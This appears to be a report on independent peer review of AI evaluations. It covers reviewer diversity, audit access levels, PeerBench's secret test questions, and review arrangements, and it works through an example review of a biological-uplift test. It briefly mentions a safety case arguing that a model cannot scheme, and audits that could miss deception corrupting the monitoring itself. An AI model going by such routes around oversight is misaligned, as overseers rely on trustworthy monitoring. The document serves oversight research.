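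Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer finds 40% of an evaluation's flaws on average, but 30% of flaws are of a kind that no machine-learning researcher would notice, such as an unrealistic laboratory procedure. Each machine-learning researcher must then find 57% of the remaining flaws. Three of them together find 64% of all flaws, and six find only 70%, which is the most any number of them could find. Three machine-learning researchers and three biologists, whose blind spots are equally large but unrelated, together find 87%.

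Reviewers also stop being independent if they read one another's comments too early, so each should read the material alone first, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did.

Developers should not choose the reviewers. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that developers who pick their own evaluators could start a race to the bottom. Journal editors choose the reviewers for papers, and a public institute could choose them for AI evaluations by drawing names at random from a list for each speciality.

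### What reviewers should receive

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers of a safety case get more than the argument and the test scores. They should be told what decision the safety case supports, precisely what harm it rules out, and how long its conclusion will hold. They also need a description of the system, including any tools and memory, and of who will use it, along with the developer's own analysis of what could go wrong. The paper suggests that reviewers also do their own analysis of possible harms and compare it with the developer's.

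Reviewers can check these documents only as far as their access allows. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies, each of which justifies more confidence than the one before. The level reflects how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is, so an auditor working at a high AAL could in principle conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

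| Level | Length | What auditors can use | An example of what they could conclude | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
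| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internal workings of important systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules | Problems in whatever the auditors didn't sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | The company reported every training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
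| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels perhaps in 2027 if somebody invested in the technology soon. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was about as long as an AAL-2 audit and included similar interviews. But AAL-2 auditors are supposed to rely mainly on evidence they gathered directly, whereas Anthropic supplied most of METR's data.

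A peer review doesn't always need AAL-2 access. A statistician can tell from the protocol alone that a sample is too small. The access level matters when the conclusion depends on something only the company can see, such as whether it left out an unfavourable test.

### When the two sides disagree

When no journal editor is involved, reviewers can't make a developer answer their comments. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting the company correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. An independent mediator would settle disputes over access quickly, so that the company couldn't stall until the reviewers ran out of time. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion about whatever they could not see, as financial auditors already do. This would give the company a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it.

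Adversarial collaboration, a term associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is a way to deal with disagreements about how to interpret evidence that both sides can see. The opponents design a study together, agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, and often bring in a neutral colleague as referee. For example, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that people's everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published a joint paper in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and continued to rise with income for the rest.

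The evidence for this method is mostly individual cases, and opponents don't always end up agreeing. The method would still suit some of the disagreements between METR and Anthropic. Before the next staff survey, the two could agree on its wording, how many people to ask, and which answers would mean that a model had crossed Anthropic's warning threshold, so that neither could later dismiss an unwelcome result by criticising the questions.

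If agreement proves impossible, an organiser can publish the review, the developer's reply and any reviewer's dissent together.

### Peer-reviewed secret questions

The methods so far apply to a whole evaluation. At NeurIPS in 2025, Wohnig and colleagues presented PeerBench, a design for reviewing test questions one set at a time while keeping them secret. They took the idea from school and professional exams, where all candidates take the same unseen test under supervision.

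A contributor to PeerBench writes a private set of questions along with code for marking the answers. The system records a digital fingerprint of both, so that the contributor can't alter them later without someone noticing. Models then answer the questions. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see a small random part of the test as images they cannot copy, check the marking and score the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2. Their average score, q, gives more weight to reviewers with better reputations. The test's weight in the models' overall results is

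w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100))

where r is the contributor's reputation, which grows with each well-rated test. If reviewers give a test an average of 1 and the contributor's reputation is 50, the weight is 0.7 + 0.15, or 0.85. The system retires tests continually and publishes each one with its reviews and the models' answers, so that anybody can look for mistakes. Contributors and reviewers would ideally put down a deposit, which they could lose for misconduct.

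The formula is too generous to established contributors. A contributor's reputation of 200 adds 0.6 to a test's weight through the second term, so a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still has a weight of 0.25. Reviewers would have to score the test below about −0.86 on average to remove it. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula is open to change. Ignoring the contributor's reputation whenever q is negative would solve this problem.

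The reviewer scores have a worse flaw. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus, and reviewers can see each other's ratings of the same test. If four reviewers miss an error in the answer key and rate a test 2, while a fifth finds it and rates the test −1, the fifth will probably lose reputation and have less influence next time, despite being right. Reviewers who regularly depart from the consensus can also lose their deposits. This discourages the independent judgement that the 78% and 95% figures depend on. A better formula would reward reviewers for finding faults that others confirm once the test is public.

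A developer that runs its own model can see the questions once the model has been tested on them, and could train a later model on them. PeerBench can test all models at the same time and then discard the questions, which is fairest but makes developers wait. It can also test a new model immediately on the current questions, some of which its developer may already have seen. Wohnig and colleagues propose offering both options and labelling each score with the one used. They present the scheme as an addition to open benchmarks, with retired questions serving as practice material.

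### Four arrangements

Journals and conferences are the most familiar setting for peer review, and all the previous methods could work through them. These venues are less suitable for a dangerous-capability test due before a release, because volunteer reviewers can rarely handle dangerous material securely and a conference with one deadline a year can't follow a company's schedule.

A public institute could instead keep a standing panel of reviewers, with contracts, security checks and secure computers already in place. Britain's AI Security Institute already gets early criticism of its own methods, and a panel would extend this to tests by developers and outside groups. When the institute designed the test, the reviewers should come from outside the institute.

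Reciprocal review among developers has a precedent in nuclear power. American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. About every four years, a team drawn largely from other plants spends a few weeks at a site, watching staff work and questioning them. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank. Operators cooperate because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. In the United States, a poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

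American plants became much safer in the decades after 1979, but regulators also tightened their rules, so it is hard to say how much the reviews contributed. Nor do the reviews guarantee safety. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the world association when three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. The association afterwards made its reviews more frequent.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear an accident at another company, but they compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn things worth billions of dollars. Nuclear operators also work under a regulator that can shut a plant. Without such a regulator, AI companies that review each other in private could agree to be lenient, and nobody outside would know. OpenAI and Anthropic at least published what they found in each other's models.

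The fourth possibility is an international consortium of developers and evaluators, which would also advise regulators and set standards. In the plan by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. The consortium would use mainly the computing power involved to judge whether the model was likely to have new and dangerous abilities. If so, evaluators would attack and test it repeatedly during training.

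The consortium would assign each evaluator the risks it knew best. It would use more than one evaluator because no single organisation is reliable enough, and each would recommend approving or rejecting the model. Evaluators might stay anonymous to the developer so they wouldn't fear losing future work, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede this may be unrealistic in such a small field. Somebody would also have to set the evaluators' fees, since developers could no longer shop around, and this may require exceptions to competition law.

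If evaluators found an unexpected danger in one model, a consortium could warn every other developer at once and coordinate a pause, which would be difficult under the other arrangements. Security researchers give similar warnings about newly discovered software flaws.

| | Speed | Secrecy | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | Usually months | Weak | Low, because reviewers are volunteers | Editors choose the reviewers, but some reviewers work for developers |
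| Panel at a public institute | Weeks, if reviewers are on call | Strong, and can include classified information | Public money for fees and staff | Free of developers' money but open to political pressure |
| Reciprocal review among developers | Weeks | Weak between rivals, strong towards the public | Companies lend each other staff | Weak |
| International consortium | Years to set up, then perhaps weeks | Harder, with people from many countries involved | High, with several evaluators for each model | Good if developers have no say in who reviews them |

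For dangerous-capability tests before a release, the panel seems best because it is the only arrangement that offers speed and strong secrecy without putting developers in charge. Journals and conferences are better for public benchmarks. A panel in one country can't bind developers in another, which is the best reason to build a consortium eventually, perhaps by having several national panels accept one another's reviews.

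### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten weeks and needs to know whether it would help a novice carry out laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. A university group proposes a test using a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. The group will recruit 40 novices, give them all internet search, and give half of them the model as well. Each person will have two days in a teaching laboratory, and the markers won't know who had the model. If the difference in success rates isn't statistically significant, the group will report that the model gives no meaningful help.

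The group sends this protocol to a public institute's panel. Such early review has a precedent in laboratory work. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes how the journal *eLife* reviewed the plans for a series of repeated cancer experiments before the researchers ran them.

| Working days | Work | Staff | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Choose reviewers and check for conflicts of interest | One official | 3 |
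| 4–8 | Read the protocol separately and write comments | Five reviewers, two days each | 10 |
| 9–10 | Meet and agree on changes | Five reviewers and the official, one day each | 6 |
| 11–13 | Revise the protocol | Three researchers | 9 |
| 14–33 | Run the test | Six researchers and laboratory staff | 120 |
| 34–38 | Mark, analyse and write up | Three researchers | 15 |
| 39–42 | Compare the report with the protocol, while the developer lists errors and sensitive details | Five reviewers, one day each | 5 |
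| 43–50 | Settle objections, remove dangerous details and publish | The official for five days and three researchers for two | 11 |

The official picks two laboratory biologists, a statistician, an engineer who tests AI models and a psychologist who runs experiments with people. One biologist notices that the procedure normally comes with a kit whose instructions cover most of the steps, so the group chooses a different procedure. The engineer points out that the public version of the model would refuse many of the questions, and the developer agrees to supply a version that doesn't.

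The statistician objects that 20 people in each group is too few. If the model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. With 40 in each group, the chance is about 80%. The statistician also objects to the group's rule, because a difference can fail to reach significance when the test is too small, and the rule could then count a weak test as evidence that the model gives no meaningful help. The group doubles its sample to 80 and agrees to report "no meaningful help" only if the 95% range for the difference lies entirely below 30 percentage points. The laboratory holds eight people at a time, so the test takes 20 days.

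Nine of the 40 people without the model succeed, and so do 15 of the 40 with it. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of

√(0.225 × 0.775/40 + 0.375 × 0.625/40) ≈ 0.10

and a 95% range from about −5 to +35 points. The group's draft says that the model provides little meaningful help. The reviewers object that the range extends above 30, so by the agreed rule the test is inconclusive, and the group changes its wording. The developer complains that the 30-point limit is arbitrary. One biologist thinks it is too high, because even a 15-point rise would be alarming. The institute publishes the protocol, the result, the reviews, the developer's complaint and the biologist's dissent. It withholds the name of the procedure and the novices' questions to the model, and says so.

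The panel can't stop the release, but the developer can't claim that an independent test found its model harmless, as it could have under the original rule.

The reviewers spend 20 person-days on the case, far less than the four person-months spent on the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. They need less time partly because they can ask the group for whatever is missing.

### Delay, leaks, scarce reviewers and collusion

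Companies will complain about the delay. In this example, review takes up 25 of the 50 working days, 13 before the test and 12 after it. The developer doesn't have to supply the model until day 14, so it can still be training the model during the first 13 days. In that case, review delays the release by 12 days. A protocol the panel has already approved can also be used for the next model. Speeding up the test would be harder. The developer must hand over a nearly finished model more than seven weeks before release, much earlier than Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

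Each extra reviewer increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something, six reviewers together have a chance of about 6%. The organiser can keep a varied team and still reduce the risk by showing each reviewer only the material they need. The statistician, for example, needs the design and the figures but not the biological details.

Reviewing evaluations takes a modest amount of work in total. Ten reviews a year like the one above would take 200 reviewer-days, roughly one full-time job divided among dozens of people. But qualified reviewers are scarce in particular specialities. Few biologists understand both weapons and language models, for example, and conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of those who do. Paying reviewers would help, since university scientists get little credit for confidential reports. The payment should come from the institute or a pooled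 fund.

Reviewers can collude without a secret agreement, because they have a reason to be gentle if they expect to meet the same people again as authors, employers or reviewers of their own work. Random assignment makes favours harder to return, and publishing the reviews lets outsiders judge how thorough they are. An organiser could also occasionally plant a few errors in a practice protocol, as the *British Medical Journal* did, and see which reviewers find them. Unlike PeerBench's formula, this would reward reviewers for being right even when everyone else is wrong.

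### What AI reviewers can catch

AI systems already check benchmarks for faults. OpenAI's automatic filter flagged problems in SWE-bench Pro, and one of the company's follow-up reviews found that 70% of the alarms were justified, while the other found 87%. Many of the faults that such checks find are mismatches between parts of a task, such as a marking rule that the instructions never mention. However, the automated check of Terminal-Bench missed 29% of the tasks that needed repair.

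Judging whether a study's conclusion is true seems much harder for machines. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that none of three automated methods was consistently effective at predicting which published claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. This result is a reason to test AI reviewers before relying on them, although these methods differ from asking a current language model to review an evaluation.

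Using several AI reviewers may also add less than it seems to. Five copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. A developer's own model would be a poor choice for reviewing tests of that developer's products. For now, an organiser could run an automated check for problems such as broken links before the human reviewers start, which would leave more of their two days for other work.
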